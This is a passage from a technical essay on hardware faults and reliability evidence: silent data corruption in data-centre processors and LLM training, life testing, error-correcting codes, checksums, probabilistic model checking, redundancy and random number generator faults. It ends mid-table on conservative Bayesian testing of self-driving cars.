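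The 2026 method does not yet cover device mismatch or noise. Mismatch is the variation between neighbouring transistors that Pelgrom's law describes. One variable can represent a process shift that affects a whole chip, but mismatch gives each transistor its own deviation, so a large network might need thousands of extra variables. The method may not match its reported speed on that harder problem. Even for process shifts, the result holds only for the polynomial model and the chosen parameter ranges, and a factory has to supply evidence for both.

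Engineers can also fit a model directly to a physical circuit. Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues, in *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits*, recorded the behaviour of a real analogue circuit and added just enough uncertainty to a simple model for its predictions to enclose every recording. For example, if the model predicts 0.50 V and the measurements range from 0.48 V to 0.53 V, the model has to allow an error from −0.02 V to +0.03 V. Engineers can then prove properties of the widened model, and the proof covers all the recorded behaviour.

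A model that covers every measurement so far may not cover what the circuit does next. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, explains that a finite number of measurements, even perfect ones, can identify a model uniquely only for special classes of system. He concludes that conformance between a model and a real system cannot be verified, and that the best option is to check it. Statistics can quantify the remaining doubt in simple cases. If n measurements of a voltage and the next one all come independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the next one falls outside the previous range is 2/(n + 1). After 1,000 measurements that is about 0.2%, provided that neither the factory nor the operating conditions have changed.

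## Hardware faults that a proof does not cover, and how they are caught

A chip can have a correct design and still give wrong answers. Some chips leave the factory with a flaw, and others develop one after years of use. If the fault stops the program or raises an error, someone can replace the part. Silent data corruption is more dangerous because the hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error, and the program carries on using it.

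*SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a system for finding faulty processors, distinguishes logic bugs from electrical defects. A logic bug, such as the Pentium's division error, is part of the design, so every chip made to that design has it. An electrical defect affects only one chip or a few. Proofs can rule out logic bugs but not electrical defects, because a defective chip does not match the design that the proof describes.

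### How a correctly designed chip fails

Manufacturing defects are often partial. A wire that is slightly too thin may still conduct, but signals take longer to pass through it. The chip passes its factory tests unless one of them uses that wire under conditions that make the signal arrive too late.

Ageing can have a similar effect. The insulation in a transistor gradually traps charge, which raises the threshold voltage and slows the transistor. Current also moves metal atoms along the wires, which raises the wires' resistance. The new 32-bit adder described earlier needed 715 ps of its 750 ps clock period. If ageing adds 6% to its gate, register and setup times, its slowest path needs 757 ps, which is longer than the clock period. An addition uses that whole path only when the incoming carry passes through all 32 columns, which happens in about one random addition in 8.6 billion. The aged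 adder therefore very occasionally gives a wrong final carry, and nothing signals the error.

Particle strikes usually leave no lasting damage. Cosmic rays produce showers of fast particles in the atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit others. A particle that hits the silicon releases charge, which can flip a stored bit. The memory cell still works, and the next write replaces the wrong value, but a program that reads the cell before then gets the wrong data.

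Rowhammer is a disturbance between neighbouring memory cells. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny charge, which leaks away unless the memory refreshes it many times a second. The cells sit in closely packed rows, and each access to one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. A program that accesses a row many thousands of times between refreshes may flip bits in its neighbours. An attacker can use this to change data that her program has no permission to write.

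According to *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 kernel's proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. They also assume that any device able to write directly to memory, such as a network card, does not overwrite the kernel. Hardware faults violate the assumption about hardware, so the proofs do not cover them.

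| Fault | What happens | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | An instruction sometimes gives a wrong result | Every instruction does what the model predicts |
| Ageing | A path becomes too slow for the clock | The same premise, which may have held when the chip was new |
| Particle strike | A stored bit flips at random | Memory keeps its contents until something writes to it |
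| Rowhammer | Repeated access to one row flips bits in another | Access to one location leaves all others unchanged |

The theorem remains true in all four cases, but it no longer describes the machine. During a Rowhammer attack, for example, memory can change in a way that the model excludes, even if the program runs only instructions that the proof permits. The developers acknowledge that their predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory, and add that traditional testing doesn't help against cosmic rays either.

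### Faulty processors in data centres

Most software relies on processors either working or visibly stopping. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google was finding "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". A core is one of a processor's independent computing units, and they called a core mercurial if it began to miscalculate. Manufacturing tests had not caught these defects. Some affected only particular components, so a small change to a program could greatly alter how often errors occurred.

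In the same year, Meta's engineers reported finding hundreds of faulty processors in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines. One machine occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

Neither company published an exact rate, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave one for Alibaba Cloud in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. Over 32 months, they tested more than a million processors from one manufacturer, using 633 test programs it supplied. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults.

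| Time of test | Faulty processors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| After system installation, before service | 2.306 |
| Regular tests during service | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

About 90% of the faulty processors failed before they entered service. The rest had passed every earlier test, including several rounds of regular testing in some cases. If the in-service rate applied independently to each processor, a cluster of 10,000 would have about a 29% chance of containing at least one such fault.

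Rates of faulty processors ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs did not have lower rates. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, puts the rate disclosed by Meta, Google and Alibaba at about 1 in 1,000, nearly three times Alibaba's own figure. These rates depend on what the tests can detect, and Wang and colleagues found some faulty processors that their test programs had missed.

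Of the 27 faulty processors studied closely, 19 made errors in calculation, and the other 8 failed to keep data consistent when several cores shared it. Some combinations of processor and test produced an error once every 100 minutes, while others produced hundreds a minute.

Heat often triggered these faults. On one processor, a test produced errors only above 59°C, which was well within the permitted range. The processor idled at about 45°C, and several days of testing below the threshold found nothing. Another processor had a defective core that failed only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling and heated it. Keeping hardware within its operating conditions, as the seL4 proofs require, therefore does not ensure that its behavior matches the model.

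Many of the errors were small. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, the power of two that multiplies the fraction. Most flipped bits were in the fraction, and 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit floating-point results changed the value by less than 0.02%. A check for implausible values would miss errors that small. Integer errors were larger, and 40.2% of those in 32-bit integers exceeded 100% of the correct value.

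### What corrupted arithmetic did to training runs

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and each step starts from the results of the one before. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, a count that excludes undetected corruption.

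Both figures come from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption with 15 that had passed. The researchers fixed the order of every calculation so that all the healthy machines gave identical results, then trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one side by side. Any difference between the two therefore came from the faulty hardware.

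To measure the errors in each part of the model, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after that part, so that errors could not accumulate. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong. On several others, the share was below one in a hundred million. The errors tended to come in bursts separated by long periods with none.

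Ma and colleagues then measured errors in the gradient, the list of numbers the training program uses to adjust each of the model's parameters. The largest error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. When they let errors accumulate over many steps, the parameters on the faulty and healthy machines grew further apart, even though the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, stayed almost identical. On one faulty machine, the model matched the one on the paired healthy machine exactly for 450 steps before it began to diverge.

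This kind of drift is often harmless. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing model on six sets of questions. Most models from the faulty machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers usually differed from the healthy models' answers about as much as they would if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one faulty machine, though, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task. The resulting model scored zero, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. The same faulty machine produced a second model that scored zero on another task.

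These experiments make the damage more visible than it might be in a large run, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. But they may understate how often errors occur. Comparing results after every part of the model reduced the load on the chips, and one machine that rarely failed during these frequent comparisons made errors at every step when the comparisons were less frequent.

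Faulty chips are rare and hard to control, so other researchers simulate the errors, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) does. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models and corrupted 1% of the training steps, flipping four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly one word affects the processing of another, caused the most lasting damage but barely changed the loss when they occurred. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss, which then faded.

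An engineer who watches only the loss may therefore miss the errors that matter most. Checking for infinite or "not a number" values doesn't help much either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examined 600 million corrupted values from simulated GPU faults and found that only 1.01% were of either kind.

Xia and colleagues instead calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. For other parts of the forward pass, they watch for sudden changes in the size of the numbers. They handle gradients differently because the effect of an error there depends mainly on the exponent. In the 16-bit format they analysed, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2^(2^j), which is 65,536 for bit 4, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. Small gradients have more zeros in the relevant bits, so they scale the gradients up by a power of two, which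 makes a flip more likely to shrink a number than enlarge it.

On models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, these measures kept training close to a fault-free run and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. The simulated faults were all transient. A permanent defect can give the same wrong answer twice, so comparing two calculations from the same chip may not detect it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults, described their cumulative effect on training as still "largely unexplored".

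### Accelerated life testing

A manufacturer can't wait ten years to learn whether a new chip lasts ten years. It can run a sample of chips at high temperature, which speeds up many kinds of ageing, and calculate how much normal use the test represents. The usual calculation assumes that the ageing process follows the Arrhenius law, which makes its rate proportional to exp(−Ea/kT). Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and Ea is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the process depends on temperature. The test then speeds up ageing by a factor of

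exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Suppose Ea is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the chip normally runs at 55°C (328.15 K), and the test runs at 125°C (398.15 K). With k = 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, Ea/k is about 8,123 K, and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is about 0.000536 per kelvin. Their product is about 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78, so one hour in the test counts as about 78 hours of normal use.

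If 231 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure, they accumulate 231,000 device-hours, equivalent to about 17.9 million device-hours at 55°C. The zero-failure bound applies to hours as it does to trials, so the failure rate is below about 3/17,900,000 per hour with 95% confidence. That is about 167 FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one expected failure per billion device-hours.

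That is a good result for a single chip, which would have about a 0.7% chance of failing in five years at 167 FIT. But the clean test does not rule out a failure every 25 days on average in a cluster of 10,000 such chips.

The bound also depends heavily on the activation energy, which engineers estimate from earlier experiments on a particular failure mechanism. If the new chip fails mainly through a mechanism with a lower activation energy, the same test is equivalent to far less normal use.

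| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 167 FIT |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 580 FIT |
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 0.7 years | 2,010 FIT |

So the calculation assumes that the same known mechanism dominates at both temperatures and that the Arrhenius law describes it throughout the range. A new material may introduce a mechanism that nobody has measured, and the test result alone would not show that the engineers had used the wrong activation energy. Heat also does little to accelerate some failures, such as those caused by particle strikes.

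Engineers who add up device-hours treat 231 chips tested for 1,000 hours as equivalent to one chip tested for 231,000 hours. This is correct only if the failure rate stays constant with age. If chips start to wear out after ten years, a test that represents nine years of use will not reveal the wear-out.

A life test must also detect failures, and an aged adder that gives a wrong carry once in several billion additions may pass every check in the oven. The results from Alibaba do not solve this problem, because they show that some defective processors make errors more often when hot, while a life test estimates how quickly sound chips become defective.

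### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word of data, so it can repair some errors when the data is read. The simplest extra bit is a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position.

Several parity bits covering overlapping groups can locate the error. Take seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, of which four are data and three are parity bits:

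- Group A contains bits 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group B contains bits 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group C contains bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If groups A and C have the wrong parity and group B has the right one, bit 5 must have flipped, because it is the only bit in both A and C but not B. The memory flips it back. An eighth bit for the parity of the whole word lets the memory distinguish one flipped bit from two. Standard error-correcting memory extends this scheme to 64 data bits with eight extra bits. It corrects any single flip in a word and detects any two.

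Error-correcting memory works well against particle strikes that flip one bit, but three flips in a word can look like one. If bits 3, 5 and 7 all flip, only group A has the wrong parity, so the memory "corrects" bit 1 and returns the wrong data without reporting an error. Rowhammer can cause several flips in the same word, so error-correcting memory makes an attack harder but not impossible.

Error-correcting memory protects only data already stored. If a processor calculates 2 + 2 = 5 and stores the result, the memory computes parity bits for 5, and every later check succeeds. Wang and colleagues point out that checksums on files and network messages have the same weakness. The checksum calculation can also go wrong, and it often uses the vector instructions that were among the most vulnerable features of Alibaba's faulty processors.

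### Checksums for matrix multiplication

To catch errors in the arithmetic itself, a program needs a way to check a result with less computation than repeating the calculation. Huang and Abraham devised one for matrix multiplication in 1984. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks, so their method suits AI systems well.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The program adds a third row to A containing its column sums, (4, 6). It adds a third column to B containing its row sums, 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives:

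| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The four numbers in the upper left are the ordinary product. The rules of arithmetic guarantee that each checksum equals the sum of its row or column. For example, the checksum 41 comes from 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, and it also equals 19 + 22.

Suppose a fault turns the 50 into 58. Row 2 then adds up to 101 instead of 93, and column 2 adds up to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where they cross, and both sums are too large by 8, so the program subtracts 8 to recover the right answer. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the extra row and column add only about 0.05% to the number of multiplications, although calculating and comparing the sums also takes time.

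Row and column checksums miss some combinations of errors. If two entries in one row change by +8 and −8, and the entries below them change by −8 and +8, every row and column still has the right sum. The checksums also miss errors in the matrices A and B that occurred before the program calculated the checksums, and errors in any other part of the computation.

Rounding is a bigger problem for AI systems. Models often train with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. A checksum can therefore disagree with the sum of its row even when the hardware works correctly. The program has to ignore disagreements below some threshold, so it also misses real errors below that threshold.

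Ma and colleagues tried a floating-point version of the check on their faulty machines. It compared each row's sum with a separately calculated checksum and reported an error when the difference exceeded a threshold proportional to ku, where k is the number of products summed for each entry and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The theory behind the threshold requires ku to be at most 0.01. With k = 4,096, ku is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but about 32 for bfloat16, and the bfloat16 check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

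With 32-bit numbers, the check flagged frequent errors on only one of the faulty machines and few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been too small to cross the threshold or may have arisen outside the matrix multiplications, or that the check may have prevented some errors by reducing the load on the chips. They conclude that recomputation may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably.

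Integer arithmetic avoids the rounding problem. Engineers often convert a trained model's parameters to small integers so that it needs less computing power, and checksums on integers can be exact. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses such checksums to identify the chip, layer, row, column and size of an error without a threshold, though the hardware that performs the check can still be faulty.

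### Fleet screening

Companies with many machines also run programs with known correct results, and remove any machine that gets one wrong. According to Meta (2022), factory tests are not enough because the vendor typically tests a processor for a few hours, and the company that assembles the server tests it for a couple of days at best. Meta therefore keeps testing while machines are in service. It takes machines out of use for longer tests with a tool called Fleetscanner, and runs short tests alongside normal work with a method called ripple.

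Short tests would find 70% of the corruption in Meta's fleet within 15 days, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*. Only longer tests could find the rest, and these were run on each machine about once every six months. A fault that the short tests miss could therefore corrupt results for months.

Choosing good tests is difficult because a processor can run far more sequences of instructions than anyone can try. *SiliFuzz* generates varied programs using software simulators, keeps those that exercise many different parts of the simulated processor, and compares their results on many real machines. An electrical defect shows up as a disagreement between machines. A logic bug can give the same wrong answer on all of them, so comparison may miss it, but a proof about the design can rule out this kind of error.

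Using the results of earlier tests can shorten screening. In one part of Alibaba's fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues built a system called Farron that gives more time to the tests that have found faults before, and briefly reduces the workload of a processor that gets too hot. A round of testing took about one hour instead of ten and a half, and found a larger share of the known errors. But they evaluated Farron on faulty processors they had already studied, so it may do less well on a new chip whose faults are unlike those of its predecessors.

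Defects seem to be harder to catch in the GPUs used to train AI models. ByteDance's engineers studied 23 defective GPUs from a production cluster and report in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard tests based on small artificial programs miss more than 60% of defective devices. The errors depended strongly on the data and on which of the GPU's units processed it. Many of the faults came from ageing, so a GPU that passed every test when new could become defective later.

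Checking the training computation itself avoids having to guess which tests will expose a fault. Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare machine to a training run. At each step, it repeats the work of one of the others, and the program compares the two gradients. Google used a similar arrangement for Gemini. One spare for 1,000 machines adds about 0.1% to the hardware, but if it checks them in turn, it checks each machine only once every 1,000 steps. Within those 1,000 steps, it will probably catch a defect that corrupts every step, but an isolated error has about a 99.9% chance of escaping. Duplicating every machine would catch nearly all such errors but require twice the hardware, and a third copy would allow a vote on which result is right.

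## Components that behave at random

A stray particle can flip any bit in a memory chip, so an engineer cannot prove that the memory never returns a wrong bit. She can instead change the requirement from "the system never fails" to "the system fails with probability at most ε", where ε is a small number she chooses. To prove this, she has to show that the probabilities of all the runs that end in failure add up to at most ε.

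The requirement must also state the period that ε covers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, discuss systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in that time, so its probability of failure on each input must not exceed about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per input would be 360,000 times weaker.

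### Probabilistic model checking

Suppose a control room sends a stop command to a machine over a radio link. A Markov chain describes the link as a set of states, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another that depend only on the current state. The chain here has four states, and a run ends when it reaches Delivered or Lost.

| From | To Delivered | To Reconnect | To Send | To Lost |
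|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Reconnect | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The requirement is that the link loses a command with probability at most 0.02. Let x be the probability of ending in Lost from Send, and y the probability of ending there from Reconnect. Each is the chance of going straight to Lost plus the chance of getting there through the other state:

x = 0.01 + 0.09y

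y = 0.05 + 0.95x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.0145 + 0.0855x. So x is 29/1829, or about 0.0159, and the link meets the requirement.

Larger chains work the same way. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general equation as **x** = A**x** + **b**. The list **b** holds each state's chance of reaching the target in one step, and the table A holds the chances of moving between the other states. The equation has exactly one solution if A leaves out every state that can never reach the target.

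This deduction is as certain as the proof about the adder, but the probabilities it uses (0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0.95 and 0.05) are less certain because they come from measurements of a radio. The assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state also needs evidence, since interference that spoils one attempt may well last long enough to spoil the next.

Some chains have too many states to fit in a computer's memory. Statistical model checking avoids the problem by simulating random runs of the model and counting failures. If 159 of 10,000 simulated commands are lost, the estimate is 1.59%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 1.8%. The estimate has sampling error in addition to any error in the model. The method is also slow when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% takes around 10¹¹ simple runs.

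Simulators can estimate the chance of a rare event with far fewer runs by splitting the event into less rare steps. Suppose that a queue overflows when it holds 15 messages, and that at every length it has a 10% chance of growing by one more before it empties. The chance of an overflow is then 10⁻¹⁵. A simulator can save the runs that reach each length, restart from them many times, and estimate each 10% step from a few thousand runs. It then multiplies the estimates.

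*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compares several tools. A simulator called modes took ten minutes to estimate the probability of a queue overflowing at 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the reference value of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Simulation can also mislead. On another queue, the tool DFTRES ran for half an hour and gave an estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, give or take 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, when the true value was 9.0 × 10⁻⁸.

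An engineer can rarely save a physical device's exact state and restart it from there thousands of times, as she can with a simulation. A simulated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore describes the model, and nobody has measured that rate on the device.

### Intervals in place of measured values

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that estimating a probability from data as a single value carries a risk of statistical error. PRISM, a widely used model checker, therefore also accepts a range such as [0.85, 0.95] for each probability. *Parametric Verification* (2019) calls a model with such ranges an interval Markov chain. Any value within a range is possible, but the probabilities of leaving each state must still add up to 1.

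Suppose the measurements of the radio link support only the following ranges, and the rest of the probability goes to Delivered or back to Send.

| Move | Single value | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Lost | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Send to Reconnect | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reconnect to Lost | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Resulting chance of losing the command | 0.0159 | 0.0069 | 0.0289 |

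With single values, the engineer could prove that the link met its limit of 0.02. With ranges, she can prove only that the chance of loss lies between 0.0069 and 0.0289, so she doesn't know whether the link meets the limit. She needs more measurements or a better radio.

Each range may also miss the true value. If three ranges each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all three contain their true values may be as low as 85%. To have 95% confidence in the final result, the engineer can use wider ranges with about 98.3% confidence each. For a model with a thousand measured probabilities, each range would need 99.995% confidence.

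Ranges that include zero cause a different problem. Suppose a transmitter with no Lost state keeps trying until its command arrives. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.9, the command eventually arrives with probability 1, but if the range is 0 to 0.9, it may never arrive. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that such ranges turn verification into something like a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities, and that verification then needs a more restricted kind of automaton to track the requirement. These ranges are common in practice because, when an event has never occurred in a set of trials, the zero-failure bound puts an upper limit on its probability but the data don't rule out zero.

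Treating every range separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose a device fails if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. With separate ranges for the two tosses, the chance of failure could be anything from 0.16 to 0.36. But both tosses use the same coin, so the chance is p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses shared quantities like p to learn models from data and reports substantially tighter estimates than separate intervals give.

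### Two-out-of-three voting

Aircraft and other critical systems often run three computers and use the answer on which at least two agree. If the voter itself works, the system fails only when two or three units fail together. If each unit fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, the system fails about three times in a million, compared with a thousand for a single unit.

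Now suppose that 1% of each unit's failures come from a cause that strikes all three units at once, such as a power surge. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten failures in a million, so the system now fails about 13 times in a million. In this example, the shared cause accounts for most of the risk when it causes more than about 0.3% of unit failures.

More reliable units help less than the formula suggests. If p falls to 0.0001 and 1% of failures are still shared, the rate of independent failures drops a hundredfold, to 0.03 in a million, but the rate of shared failures drops only tenfold, to one in a million.

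If the units do not fail independently, a proof that assumes they do can be valid but give the wrong failure probability. Without that assumption, the engineer can prove only a much weaker bound. Every system failure involves at least two unit failures, and the three units together average 3p failures per use, so the system fails with probability at most 3p/2. That bound is 1,500 in a million, which is higher than the failure rate of one unit.

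Testing can't easily show that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If two actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not include a joint failure. An engineer might then conclude that the programs are independent when the system is about a thousand times less reliable than she thinks.

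For software, the assumption of independent failures has proved false when researchers could test it. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli think independence is a more reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers with separate casings and power supplies, though they add that nobody can prove or test it. Three chips on one board share a power supply and heat one another, so the case for independence is weaker for them.

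Formal verification can still rule out one important common cause, a logic bug in the design of all three chips. The engineer then needs evidence only about the physical causes the chips share.

### Hardware random number generators

Some components are supposed to be random. Cryptographic keys must be numbers nobody can guess, and a program cannot make them by itself because it always computes the same output from the same input. Processors therefore contain a noise source, a circuit that turns physical noise into bits. One common design samples a ring oscillator, the loop of inverters described earlier, whose timing varies slightly because of heat.

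Security depends on how easily an attacker can guess the output. Engineers measure this with min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. A fair bit has one bit of min-entropy, and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.6 has about 0.74. If the bits are independent, a key made from 128 such bits is about as hard to guess on the first try as a key made from 94 fair bits.

Testing a noise source's output cannot show that it is unpredictable. If someone encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher, the result passes the usual statistical tests, but anyone who knows the key can predict every bit. The two leading standards, SP 800-90B from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and AIS 20/31 from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, therefore require the manufacturer to justify its claim of unpredictability from the way the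 noise source works. For physical sources, AIS 20/31 requires a stochastic model, a mathematical account of the randomness that engineers can check against measurements.

Both standards also call for health tests while the device is in use, because a working noise source may later break. One test raises an alarm when the same value appears too many times in a row. After any bit, a fair source repeats that bit 20 more times only about once in a million tries, so a run of 21 identical bits suggests the source is stuck. The test would miss a source that repeats a long, fixed pattern.

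In October 2025, AMD disclosed a fault in RDSEED, an instruction that returns random numbers, on its "Zen 5" processors. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms, but not the 64-bit form, could return zero too often while setting the flag that signals success. The fault first became public on the Linux kernel mailing list, and kernel developers added a fix that checks the version of the processor's internal code, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-68313 Detail*.

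A program that followed the manual could therefore use a predictable number in a key. Its author might have proved that the program checks the flag every time and never uses a value after a reported failure. The proof would be correct, but it would assume that a value is random whenever the flag signals success, which was false on these chips.

A correct 16-bit generator returns zero about once in 65,536 calls, so a single zero would not have revealed the fault. Only the rate of zeros was wrong. AMD describes the problem as a potential misclassification of failure as success, and a health test on the noise source alone could miss an error that arises at a later stage. As a temporary workaround, AMD suggested that software treat every zero as a failure and try again. This loses almost no randomness, since a 16-bit number that can't be zero still has 15.99998 bits of min-entropy.

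### AI chips that compute with noise

Analogue AI chips have a similar problem. The 2026 method for verifying analogue neural networks, described earlier, encloses the effects of manufacturing variation but leaves out noise. Thermal noise has no fixed upper limit in the usual model, so no finite enclosure contains every value it could take. An engineer who includes thermal noise has to allow a small probability of error.

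Suppose an analogue circuit chooses correctly between two answers unless noise shifts its output by at least 0.05 V in the wrong direction. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 V, the circuit errs about 0.6% of the time. Averaging four readings with independent noise halves the standard deviation and reduces the error rate to about 3 in 10 million. As in the vote, however, a shared source of error limits the benefit. If half the variance comes from a disturbance that is the same in all four readings, such as a ripple in the supply voltage, the error rate falls only to about 8 in 10,000.

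Other chips are random on purpose, because some AI methods need samples from a probability distribution. An engineer can check a single output bit fairly easily. She needs about 800,000 independent samples to check with 95% confidence that the bit is 1 with probability 0.3, to within 0.001. But she cannot measure the probability of every joint outcome of 100 bits, because there are about 10³⁰ of them. She needs a model of how the circuit links the bits, and evidence for that model, just as the maker of a random number generator does.

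### Very low failure rates

Testing can directly support a claimed failure rate if the rate isn't too low. If a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, its average time between failures has to be about 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli calculate the average time it would take to see even one failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
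| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. A curve fitted to these figures implies that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Even if the curve stayed accurate that far, the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

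The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system receives one input a day, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Butler and Finelli doubt that counting inputs helps much with flight control and similar systems, which handle many inputs a second and often take longer to test an input than to process it in operation. It helps with a system that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, if the tests resemble real emergencies.

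Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in 1993. The main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, IEC 61508, nevertheless highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The recommendation is consistent with this limit because testing can reveal that a system is unreliable long before it could confirm ultra-high reliability.

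### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved part of it correct or seen how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify so much detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion can depend mostly on those details.

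Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs an engineer can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain target, instead of a full prior distribution. It then calculates the least favourable result across every prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose a company aims to make its cars a hundred times safer and is 90% confident, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. The paper calculates how far the cars must drive without a fatality to support 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

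In the worst case that fits these beliefs, there are only two possibilities. Either the cars only just meet the company's target, with a fatality rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, or they only just fail to match human drivers, with a rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. After n miles without a fatality, the odds in favour of the safer cars have grown by a factor of

(1 − ε)ⁿ/(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^((p − ε)n)

Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The tests therefore have to multiply the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. A classical test that uses no prior knowledge takes 275 million miles.

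| Confidence before road tests | Odds before road tests | Required increase in the odds | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
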